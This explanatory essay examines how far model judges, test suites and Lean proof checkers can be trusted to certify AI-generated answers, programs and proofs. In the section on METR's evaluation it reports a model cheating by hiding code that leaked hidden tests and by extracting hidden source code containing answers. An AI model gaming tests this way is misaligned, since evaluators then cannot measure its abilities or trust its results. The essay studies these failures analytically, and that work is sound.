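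Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found a similar pattern in a public collection of verdicts by eight model judges on answers to competition mathematics problems. On average, a judge accepted 51% of the wrong answers. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six judges, compared with about 15% expected if the judges had erred independently. Taking the majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised *f* from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of difficult science questions, however, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and the majority vote reduced *f* by a quarter. Whether additional verdicts help therefore depends on the questions and has to be measured.

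Some errors are hard to spot and would fool even unrelated judges. But there is a further reason to expect shared errors when the judge has had the same training as the answerer. A language model writes a false lemma because its training has made those words probable. A copy of the model uses the same probabilities when it reads the lemma, so it also treats the lemma as plausible. The copy can still catch slips that came from an unlucky random choice of words, because it would usually have written something else, but it will tend to miss mistakes that the model makes every time.

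Models from different companies also have some of this problem, because they learn from much of the same text. Neither Grayzel nor Iyengar compared related judges with unrelated ones on the same wrong answers, so their figures don't show how much of the overlap comes from shared training.

### Seven hundred Erdős problems

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, by Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), the model judge was part of the system that wrote the answers. In December 2025, the researchers ran Aletheia, a research system built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on 700 problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. Aletheia checks its own solutions in ordinary language. Mathematicians then reviewed the 212 answers that passed this check.

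| Result of expert review | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 |
| Impossible to grade clearly, for example because the question was open-ended | 12 |

Of the 200 answers that the experts could grade, 68.5% were flawed and 6.5% were correct answers to the intended question. Nobody graded the attempts that Aletheia had rejected, so *f* is unknown. Excluding the 12 unclear cases, Aletheia failed to produce even a technically correct answer to 625 problems, and it presented a wrong answer as a likely solution for 137 of them (22%).

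These figures don't show that the check was useless. The problems had been open for a long time, at least officially, so the prior odds of a correct answer were very low. The check also reduced 700 problems to 212, which a small team could read. But passing it was weak evidence that an answer was correct.

The 50 answers that missed the intended question are statement mismatches, and better checking of the mathematics wouldn't have caught them. Many came from terms with more than one accepted meaning. "Convolution", for example, can refer to two different ways of combining sequences, and Aletheia hadn't received the database's conventions. In other cases the database or Erdős himself had left out a condition, which made the problem too easy. Aletheia found a correct and non-trivial solution to problem 75, but outside experts pointed out that the statement was not what Erdős had meant. The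 mistake was in one of his own papers, and the database had copied it accurately.

The experts didn't always agree either. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original answer to problem 1051. Four accepted it, but the fifth objected to a step that Aletheia justified only by appealing to standard theorems. They discussed it and still couldn't agree, so Feng and colleagues used a different answer from a later run. Checking whether someone had already solved a problem took the most work. The team once thought nine of the solutions were new, but by February 2026 only four still counted as new, and the team thinks it plausible that people had already found even those without publishing them.

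Others have searched for formal proofs of Erdős problems. A formal proof removes doubt about whether the argument is valid, but not about what the question means.

### Tests that are too strict and tests that are too lenient

When programmers fix a bug, they usually add tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new. SWE-bench, a widely used measure of AI programming ability, reuses these tests. A model gets a description of a bug and the code from before the fix. It doesn't see the tests, and its solution counts as correct if it passes all of them.

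A test suite can reject correct programs, which lowers *a*, or accept wrong ones, which raises *f*. Someone with a program that has passed mainly needs to know *f*. Someone comparing benchmark scores needs to know both, because rejecting correct programs makes a model's score too low and accepting wrong ones makes it too high.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) is mostly about tests that are too strict. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that software engineers had already screened. OpenAI audited 138 that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One test suite imported a function called `get_annotation`, so an otherwise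 correct solution that used a different name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour beyond what the description covered. For example, one description covered only one of three bugs that programmers had fixed together, but the tests covered all three.

The 59.4% corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark, though people sometimes quote it as if it applied to the whole benchmark. The audit provides almost no evidence about lenient tests, because it included only problems that o3 often failed. A problem whose tests accept nearly anything would rarely have made it into the sample.

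The audit also found that every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their official solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors had considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that wasn't in the description. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Its solution may have been fine, but passing the tests was poor evidence that the model could fix an unfamiliar bug.

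OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro but retracted that advice after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public problems are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 problems. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, and a separate team of engineers judged 249 broken. This audit did count lenient tests, which let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named them as the main flaw in 9.4% of all the problems, and the agents did so in 4.1%. The true share could be higher than either figure because nobody reviewed the problems that the filter hadn't flagged.

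The 9.4% is the share of problems with lenient tests, not the false acceptance rate, which also depends on what the models submit. The best models passed 80.3% of the problems. If 30% are broken, at most 70 percentage points of that score can come from sound problems, so at least 10 points come from broken ones. Some of those passes may be incomplete solutions that lenient tests accepted, and others may come from models that guessed or remembered an unstated requirement.

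More tests reveal more errors. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) used as its standard for correctness an extended version of HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, with many additional hidden tests. One exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list. A program that passed the original tests turned every decimal into a whole number, which went unnoticed because those tests contained only whole numbers. Another program failed when the list was empty.

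Iyengar calculated *f* for the original tests on programs from 17 models. The tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early and weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. A plausible reason is that a stronger model's wrong programs more often work on ordinary inputs and fail only in rare cases that the tests don't cover.

Stroebl and colleagues nevertheless found that a program that passes is more likely to be wrong if it comes from a weaker model. The two results are compatible because a strong model writes far fewer wrong programs. Suppose the weak model is right 5% of the time and the strong one 90% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program. With Iyengar's values of *f*, a program that passes has a 78% chance of being correct if the weak model wrote it and a 97% chance if the strong one did.

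### When the model attacks the test

A model can also pass a test by hacking it. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in June on its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

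METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depends almost entirely on how it scores these attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
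|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure seems the most sensible rule, since cheating doesn't show that the model can do the task. But the model might have been able to do the task without cheating, so 11.3 hours may be too low. It may also be too high, because any cheating that METR didn't detect counted as success. METR relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI, to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals.

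METR could produce three estimates because it had read the records of what the model did. Someone who sees only that a program passed its tests can't tell whether the model solved the task honestly or used a break-in to pass.

### What happens after a hundred tries

A judge that rarely makes mistakes can still be a poor filter if it sees enough wrong answers. Suppose a model can't solve a certain problem, and the judge accepts 2% of wrong answers. The judge rejects one wrong answer with probability 0.98. If the tries are independent, it rejects all of *N* wrong answers with probability 0.98ᴺ, so

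**probability that it accepts at least one wrong answer = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ**

For *f* = 2% and *N* = 100 this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The user then sees a single answer, approved by a judge that is wrong only one time in fifty, but the answer is certainly wrong because the model never produced a right one.

In an invented example, a model faces 1,000 problems. It always solves 700 of them and never solves the other 300. The judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones, and the model keeps trying until the judge accepts an answer or the tries run out.

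| Tries allowed per problem | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 665 | 6 | 99% |
| 10 | 700 | 55 | 93% |
| 100 | 700 | 260 | 73% |
| unlimited | 700 | 300 | 70% |

With unlimited tries, the judge eventually accepts an answer to every problem, and 70% of the accepted answers are correct, the same share as with no judge. Almost every answer it accepts after the tenth try is wrong, so it helps a great deal to know how many tries an answer took.

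Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same thing in mathematical solutions used for training. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic check accepted a solution. Human experts judged 28% of the accepted solutions to be wrong when the model had needed two attempts, 35% after three or four, and 49% after five to eight. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, with a correct final answer but faulty reasoning. Two language models that reviewed the accepted solutions found far fewer errors, judging 24% and 13% of those in the hardest group to be wrong.

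#### The ceiling on accuracy

For a problem that the model solves some of the time, more tries have a real benefit. Let *p* be the share of its attempts that are correct. Iyengar proves that if one picks a random answer from those the judge accepts, the probability of ending up with a correct one is

[*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*)] × [1 − (1 − *pa* − (1 − *p*)*f*)ᴺ].

The factor on the right is the probability that the judge accepts at least one of the *N* answers, and it approaches 1 as *N* grows. The factor on the left is the probability that an accepted answer is correct. It doesn't depend on *N*, so it is a ceiling on the success rate, however many tries are made. If *p* is 1%, *a* is 95% and *f* is 2%, a single try succeeds about 1% of the time and a hundred tries about 31%. The ceiling is 32%, so a thousand more tries would add very little, and about two thirds of the accepted answers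 would still be wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues had described this ceiling in 2024. They generated at least 200 programs per exercise with most of their models, used the original HumanEval tests to select programs, and then ran the hidden tests. Many of the weaker models would not match the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt even with unlimited tries. The researchers also calculated the best number of tries when wrong programs do harm, which is zero if the harm is great enough. When a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number was five or fewer for all four models compared, even if computing is free.

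*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) later measured how quickly the benefit disappears as a judge gets worse. A small model solved 21% of a set of school mathematics problems on a single try. With 32 tries per problem, a perfect judge could reach 77%, the share of problems with at least one correct answer. Reversing 10% of that judge's verdicts at random reduced accuracy to 53%, and reversing 30% reduced it to 29%. A judge that only checked whether the answer had the right format reached 21%, no better than a random pick, because it accepted right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate.

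Errors accumulate when people keep the accepted answers and build on them. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI systems that make discoveries, shows that at a fixed *f*, wrong results can be added to the accepted answers faster than new correct ones. Once a system has found the correct results within its reach, it has few new ones left to add but can keep producing wrong ones, so a judge that was good enough at the start may no longer be good enough.

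Someone who draws *N* answers therefore has to reduce *f* roughly in proportion to 1/*N*. Keeping the probability of an accepted wrong answer below 1% over 100 tries requires an *f* of about 0.01%. Freivalds' test for matrix products can reach that with a few more rounds, but a model judge that is asked again often repeats the same mistake. Rejecting more correct answers to lower *f* can be worthwhile, because further tries can replace them. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) makes this point about combining several weak judges. In Grayzel's results, requiring all three open models to agree, rather than two, cut *f* from 16.2% to 6.8% and *a* from 91% to 78%.

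The 87% figure assumes that the judge is equally likely to accept every wrong answer. Suppose instead that it accepts *all* wrong answers to 2% of the problems and none to the rest. Its average *f* is still 2%, but now a hundred tries produce an accepted wrong answer for only 2% of the problems the model can't solve. Real judges are somewhere between these extremes, so an *f* measured on single answers isn't enough to predict how often a wrong answer will be accepted in a hundred tries. The developers have to measure that directly.

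### When passing tests is good evidence

Tests best support a claim about a program when they are hidden from the model, numerous, written independently of the program, and not used to select it.

Hidden tests prevent a model from writing a program that handles only the test cases. Keeping them out of the prompt isn't enough, because models have remembered published solutions and GPT-5.6 Sol accessed hidden material during the test. Using unpublished tests and running them on a computer the model can't reach avoids both problems.

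The number of tests a program passes limits how often it could still fail. As with a chatbot's track record, a program that passes all 300 of its tests could still fail about 1% of the time, even if the tests are a random sample of the inputs it will face in use. Variety matters as much as number, since 300 lists of whole numbers wouldn't have exposed the program that mishandled decimals. The human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, fell far short in both number and variety.

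Independent tests matter because the same misunderstanding can otherwise affect both a program and its tests. If a model reads "the positive numbers" as including zero and then writes its own tests, those tests will require the program to include zero. Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people and did not determine how much worse the results would be with tests written by models.

Selection is the condition that people most easily overlook. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, each of which fails on a different 3% of inputs. Each program has a 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of passing 100 random tests, so at least one almost certainly passes. A developer who keeps that one has a program with a perfect score and a 3% failure rate. It would have only about a 5% chance of passing 100 new tests. Stroebl and colleagues note that they would have missed the errors they found if they had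 used the same tests to select and score programs.

If a program meets all four conditions, random tests can justify a claim about typical use. They are much weaker evidence about inputs that someone chooses to make it fail. If a program mishandles one input in a billion, a million random tests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who reads the code might find it in an afternoon.

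## What a proof checker does and what its acceptance guarantees

A proof can rule out the failures that tests miss, but only if every step is valid. In a *formal proof*, the steps are small enough for a program to check against fixed rules.

Such a proof starts from *axioms*, statements assumed without proof, and uses rules to derive new statements from them. Suppose S means "the number after", so that 1 is S0 and 2 is SS0, and addition has two rules, *n* + 0 = *n* and *n* + S*m* = S(*n* + *m*). To prove that 1 + 1 = 2, one applies the second rule to S0 + S0, which gives S(S0 + 0), and then the first, which gives SS0. A program can check this just by comparing symbols. In Lean, the whole proof is the single word `rfl`, short for reflexivity. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* uses it as its first example. The kernel, the small part of Lean that does the final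 checking, computes both sides and confirms that they are the same.

Most proofs need more than calculation, and for these Lean uses an idea from programming. Programming languages sort values into types, such as whole numbers or pieces of text. In Lean, every proposition is also a type, and its values are its proofs. A proof of "*A* and *B*" is a pair that contains a proof of *A* and a proof of *B*. A proof of "if *A* then *B*" is a function that turns any proof of *A* into a proof of *B*. The proposition `False` is a type with no values. Lean checks a proof by checking that a value has the type its author claims, as compilers have done for decades.

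### A short theorem from source text to acceptance

This theorem states that if *A* and *B* both hold, then so do *B* and *A*:

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The brackets after the name introduce two propositions and a proof `h` that both hold. The statement comes after the next colon, and its proof comes after `:=`.

1. A large program called the elaborator expands the text. It replaces the angle brackets with `And.intro`, the rule that combines a proof of *X* and a proof of *Y* into a proof of "*X* and *Y*", and fills in details that the author left out.
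2. The kernel works out the type of the result. Since `h` is a proof of *A* ∧ *B*, its right half is a proof of *B* and its left half is a proof of *A*, so the new pair is a proof of *B* ∧ *A*.
3. The kernel compares this type with the statement. They match, so it accepts the theorem. If the author had written `⟨h.left, h.right⟩`, the pair would have been a proof of *A* ∧ *B*, and Lean would have reported an error.

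The author could have written `by grind` instead of the pair. This command starts a search program that combines several methods of automatic reasoning. How the program searches doesn't matter, because it has to produce an ordinary proof, which the kernel checks like any other. A bug in the search program, or a mistake by a language model that writes Lean, can waste time or produce a bad proof, which the kernel rejects.

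This arrangement is about fifty years old. In the early 1970s Robin Milner's program LCF stored every step of a proof and kept running out of memory. His next version stored only the theorems. To ensure that each one had been proved, Milner designed a programming language, ML, in which theorems had their own type. Only a few functions, one for each rule of the logic, could create a value of that type. Users could write any search program, but it had to call those functions to produce a theorem. Lawrence Paulson, who built the proof assistant Isabelle, traces the history from LCF to Isabelle and the related system HOL in *50 years of proof assistants*.

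Automath, which Nicolaas de Bruijn had begun in the late 1960s, instead wrote out the complete proof so that anyone could check it with a small program of their own. The requirement that proofs be checkable in this way is now called the *de Bruijn criterion*. Lean meets it, as does Rocq, an older system formerly called Coq, so someone who distrusts Lean's kernel can write another one and run it on the same proof.

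### What acceptance guarantees

When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the guarantee is that

**the formal statement follows from the listed axioms, provided the trusted base works.**

The *trusted base* is everything that has to work correctly for the guarantee to hold but that the guarantee doesn't cover. It includes the kernel, the tools that pass the proof to it and the computer they run on.

A proof checker's guarantee applies to the formal statement, and a referee still has to find out whether that statement is the one in the paper. De Bruijn hoped for more, writing in 1991 that referees of papers with computer-checked proofs needn't bother about correctness and could concentrate on whether the work is interesting and new (quoted in Bernstein 2025, *Papers with computer-checked proofs*).

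Lean's reference manual describes four checks of increasing strength.

| Check | What it adds | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Blue ticks in the editor | The kernel has accepted this proof | The authors of all imported files, who may have left gaps or added axioms |
| `#print axioms` | A list of every axiom behind the proof, including those in imported files | That nobody bypassed the kernel |
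| `lean4checker` | A second run of the stored proofs through the kernel | That no imported code attacked the computer or changed how Lean reads the statement |
| `comparator` | An isolated build, and a comparison with a trusted copy of the statement | The trusted copy, the kernel, the logic, and comparator and its isolation |

The manual distinguishes honest proofs, whose authors may make mistakes, from malicious ones, whose authors try to trick the system. It classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. That seems right for models trained to get their proofs accepted, whether or not anyone intended a trick.

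### When the formal statement isn't the intended one

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. This code, a slight variant of his, looks like a statement of it:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
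  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. With *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 and *n* = 3, both sides are 0, so the statement is false. It still compiles, because `def` only names a statement, whether or not it is true. Requiring *a*, *b* and *c* to be positive repairs it.

This mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove the statement unless Lean itself is faulty. A misstatement is more dangerous if it makes a claim trivially true. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes one from CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems in Lean. The problem concerned the smallest period of a sequence, the shortest distance after which it repeats. The formal version required that no number below *N* be a period. But every sequence has period 0, because each element equals itself, so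 no sequence could meet the conditions. The theorem was therefore true whatever its conclusion, and a prover could derive it from the contradiction without doing any combinatorics.

Misstatements of this kind are more common among the statements AI systems prove than among the statements they are given. Suppose people formalise 1,000 open problems and get 5% of the statements wrong, and half of those become trivially true. An AI prover then proves the 25 trivial statements and 10 of the correctly stated ones. Although only 2.5% of the statements were trivial by mistake, they account for 71% of the accepted proofs, which therefore prove something nobody meant to ask.

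Even after a checker accepts a proof, it can be hard to settle whether the proof exploited a flaw in the formal statement. In late 2025 an AI system called Aristotle produced a Lean proof for Erdős problem 124. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, it exploited a formulation weaker than the one Erdős intended. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the collection the formal statement came from, agrees that the statement contained an unintended extra condition but reports that the proof did not rely on it. Both accounts could be right only if the statement was also too weak in some other way.

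#### Definitions behind the statement

A statement can also look right but be wrong because of the definitions it uses. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who believe they have proved something, warns that Lean's syntax is flexible enough for someone to redefine the natural numbers and then "prove" what looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Someone can also give the name `TheRiemannHypothesis` to a different statement.

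Authors can accidentally change the meaning of a formal statement by overlooking how Lean defines arithmetic. A function in Lean must return a value for every input of its type, so Lean's library defines 2/0 as 0 and, for natural numbers, 2 − 3 as 0. The claim that (*a* − *b*) + *b* = *a* for all natural numbers is therefore false in Lean, since (2 − 3) + 3 is 3, not 2.

The usual protection is to take definitions from Mathlib, a large library of Lean mathematics that human experts review, but it doesn't yet cover everything. Buzzard describes a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that needs over 10,000 lines of definitions and supporting code on top of Mathlib. The formal classification of finite simple groups, one of the large machine-checked proofs of 2026, depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims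 to have checked its definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that the system proved it. This is good evidence against some errors, because if the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, that group would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But it doesn't rule out a definition so broad that every simple group satisfies it, which would make the theorem easy to prove.

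### How often formal statements are wrong

Several groups have measured this. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) examined a widely used set of competition problems. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) reports a pilot study in which an AI system formalised statements from graduate-level analysis. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested eight AI systems on textbook statements, counting how many outputs compiled and how many of those reviewers accepted as faithful to the original. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues wrote formal versions of the main theorems of 50 papers from one of the top journals in pure mathematics.

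| Statements | Who formalised them | Wrong or unfaithful | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition problems | People | about 40% | *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* |
| 50 main theorems of research papers | Experts, followed by human review | 22% | Browning and colleagues |
| Graduate-level analysis | One AI system | 19% | *The Faithfulness Gap* |
| 227 textbook statements | Eight AI systems | between 1.3% and 29.5% of outputs compiled but were not accepted | *Beyond Compilation* |

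The studies used different criteria and different mathematics, so the rows can't be compared closely. At the upper end of the last row, 87.2% of a system's outputs compiled, but reviewers accepted only 57.7%. A majority of the human reviewers wrongly accepted at least three statements that Lean could show to be unfaithful.

The second row is the most worrying. The team had experience with Lean, spent ten months on the 50 statements and reviewed each one in depth. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then audited the statements and found mistakes in 11. In seven other cases, they found that the published paper had left out a condition, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem is false. For example, one paper gives an upper bound that contains the logarithm of a size. If that size is 1, the upper bound is 0, but the quantity it bounds is positive. The team fixed everything before releasing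 the statements. By 2 October 2026, nobody had found another mistake, and 40 of the statements had accepted proofs. Those 40 are therefore not false by accident, though they could still be too weak.

Formalised statements still need repairs after they are in use. Browning and colleagues count 511 merged fixes for misstatements in the Formal Conjectures collection, which then held 3,604 formalised statements. A single statement can need several fixes, so 511 out of 3,604 is not an error rate.

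Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five sets of Lean problems and their variants. They got 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a machine-checked proof that the problem was defective. The same problem may appear in several variants, so these counts aren't error rates. When they corrected 20 statements that had been impossible to prove, one AI prover went from solving none of them to three, and another from none to two. Misstated problems can therefore make a prover look worse than it is, as well as better.

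#### Translation can hide the error

Translation is worst at preserving errors in the original answer, which are what a checker most needs to catch. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' written proofs by translating each step into Lean. Experts found that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). A common cause was a small mistake by the student, such as omitting a transpose, so that two matrices had sizes that can't be multiplied. The Lean version then wouldn't compile, so the system edited it until it did, which corrected the student's mistake. The kernel may then accept a step that the student never wrote. The false acceptance rate *f* of the whole process can therefore be well above zero even if the kernel never makes a mistake.

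The same could happen when an AI system formalises its own paper. The system might succeed by proving a repaired version of the argument, leaving the error in the paper.

Sometimes the formal statement is about something other than the paper's main theorem. Among the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October, Buzzard counts 290 that come with Lean code. In around 38 of these, the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees that a paper comes with Lean code could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem.

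#### Finding misstatements

Language models can help find misstatements, but they also raise many false alarms. In a test by Ammanamanchi and colleagues on 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so people have to identify the false ones.

Trying to prove and disprove a statement is often more informative. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures regularly run provers on the whole collection, and a surprisingly easy proof or disproof usually means that the statement was formalized incorrectly. They also add small test statements about new definitions. For example, a test stating that 1 is not prime would fail if the definition of "prime" included 1.

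The best protection is for other people to write the statement before the proof exists. When the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture appeared, the collection already contained a formal version of the conjecture, and a formal proof showed that the counterexample refutes it. Whoever wrote that statement had no reason to make it easy to refute and didn't know what the counterexample would be.

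### Open steps, extra axioms and hidden conditions

Authors often build a long formal proof from the top down and leave some steps for later. In Lean they mark such a step with `sorry`, which makes Lean accept it without a proof by using `sorryAx`, an axiom that can prove anything. A theorem that relies on a `sorry` in an imported file still gets the blue ticks, but `#print axioms` will list `sorryAx` for it.

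The same command reveals axioms that someone has added. Lean's *Axioms*, a chapter of the manual, shows how much damage one can do:

```
axiom false_is_true : False
theorem two_eq_five : 2 = 5 := false_is_true.elim
```

The first line is an unsound axiom because it assumes a proof of `False`. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the second line is a valid proof that 2 = 5, given that axiom. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found 199 uses of unsound axioms in ProverBench, a set of 325 problems.

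Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three axioms. One makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, another allows choosing an element from any nonempty type, and the third allows treating related objects as equal. A reader wants the report to list no axioms other than these. The `swap` theorem needs none of them.

Another entry, `Lean.trustCompiler`, means that part of the proof is a calculation that Lean compiled and ran as an ordinary program. This is much faster, but it also requires trusting the whole compiler. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that compiler bugs have led to proofs of `False`.

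The command doesn't reveal when an author has turned an unproved step into a condition of the theorem. If a proof needs a lemma that the author can't prove, the author can add "if the lemma holds" to the theorem and get a complete proof with no extra axioms. This can happen without any intention to deceive. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol formalised almost an entire paper in eight days. On the second day, formalisation revealed gaps that several independent AI reviews had missed, and the model repaired them. But a comparison of the finished Lean code with the paper showed that the formal version of the main theorem relied, in two of its branches, on extra conditions that nobody had derived from the paper's assumptions. Only reading the formal statement next to the paper can reveal this, because the kernel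 accepts any valid proof of the formal statement, including its extra conditions.

### Whether the code compiles

Nobody can know that published Lean code proves a theorem until someone has compiled it. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of Lean on Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory trying to compile them. He told the company that he couldn't make any claims about the code until he had seen it compile. He then compiled it on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

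Lean changes so often that code may compile with one version and fail with the next, so authors have to specify which version they used. The build also has to include the file with the main theorem, or it can succeed without Lean checking that file. Compiling Lean code can run arbitrary commands on the computer, which could delete files or interfere with later checks, so Buzzard compiled the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment.

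Lean sometimes reports success when the kernel hasn't checked a proof. In versions before 4.20.0, a bug in the `apply?` command could make an unfinished proof look finished. At least three proofs claimed for the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. These proofs had never gone through the kernel in the normal way, so the kernel wasn't at fault.

### Faults in the kernel

A *soundness bug* is a fault that lets a proof assistant accept a proof of `False`. Nearly every well-known system has had one, including Isabelle, HOL Light and Rocq. In 2020 Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote that people had found about one critical bug a year in Rocq, then called Coq.

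Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu published a clear example from Isabelle in 2015 that uses two definitions. Let *T* be a type whose elements are "true" and the value of a statement *c*, and let *c* be the statement that *T* has two different elements. If *c* is true, *T* contains only "true", so *c* is false. If *c* is false, *T* contains both "true" and "false", so *c* is true. Isabelle was supposed to reject circular definitions, but it missed this one because the circularity went through a type.

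Such bugs seem to have done little harm. When Schmalz (2012) asked on a mailing list whether any prover gave stronger guarantees than Isabelle, Paulson replied that he had never seen a piece of work spoilt by soundness bugs in a theorem prover, but many spoilt by "unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties". But he was describing work by people who weren't looking for such bugs.

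A deliberate search can find more of these bugs. In early 2026, experts guided Claude Opus 4.6 in a search for proofs of `False`. The model found seven in Rocq but none in Lean's official kernel. One likely reason is that Rocq's kernel does more, including checking modules and deciding whether recursive definitions terminate, so it has more code that could contain bugs. The result for Lean was reassuring, but it didn't show that the kernel had no bugs, and by that August someone had published a soundness bug in it.

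#### Checking with several kernels

Because Lean keeps its proofs, other programs can check them again. Lean's developers list several besides the official kernel in C++, including nanoda, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that having more than one helps because a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. A false proof would have to get past all of them. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* reports that every kernel accepted the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced in November.

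This is a much stronger defence than asking several language models to read the same proof, because each kernel follows exact rules and people can examine its code. But the kernels' errors aren't always independent. Mario Carneiro wrote lean4lean by following the official C++ code closely, and he warns that lean4lean probably shares some of that code's bugs. If AI systems write new kernels after reading the official one, they could copy its bugs too. Kernels may also receive the proof from the same export program, and a mistake there would affect all of them. And if Lean's logic contained a contradiction, even perfect, independently written kernels would accept a proof of `False`.

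Checking a proof with more kernels doesn't catch errors in the formal statement. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 5% of formal statements are wrong and one proof in a million exploits a kernel bug. A perfect second kernel would reduce the total risk from about 5.0001% to 5%. A second kernel is more useful when a model has had millions of attempts to find a bug, but someone still has to read the statement to check that it's correct.

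### Whether the logic is consistent

A logic is *consistent* if nobody can derive a contradiction from its axioms and rules. We can't assume that a logic is consistent. The first version of Per Martin-Löf's type theory, an ancestor of the type theories behind Rocq and Lean, turned out to be inconsistent in the early 1970s because it allowed a type of all types.

If Lean's logic is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. This follows from Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which applies to any formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list.

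This follows quickly from Löb's theorem, the subject of *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*. According to Löb, if a system proves "if *C* is provable, then *C* is true", it also proves *C*. When *C* is `False`, the quoted statement means that `False` isn't provable, in other words that the system is consistent. So a system that proves its own consistency also proves `False`. A system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence anyway, since an inconsistent system can prove everything, including that it is consistent.

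People can prove a logic consistent from stronger assumptions. In 2006 John Harrison used HOL Light to check a proof that its own basic logic is consistent, but he had to assume there is a very large infinite set whose existence that logic can't prove. In 2019 Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent if the usual axioms of set theory are consistent together with a series of similar assumptions. Many set theorists are comfortable with these assumptions, but nobody can prove them from the usual axioms. Anyone who doubts Lean for this reason has a similar reason to doubt much of ordinary mathematics, since nobody can prove set theory consistent without assuming something stronger either.

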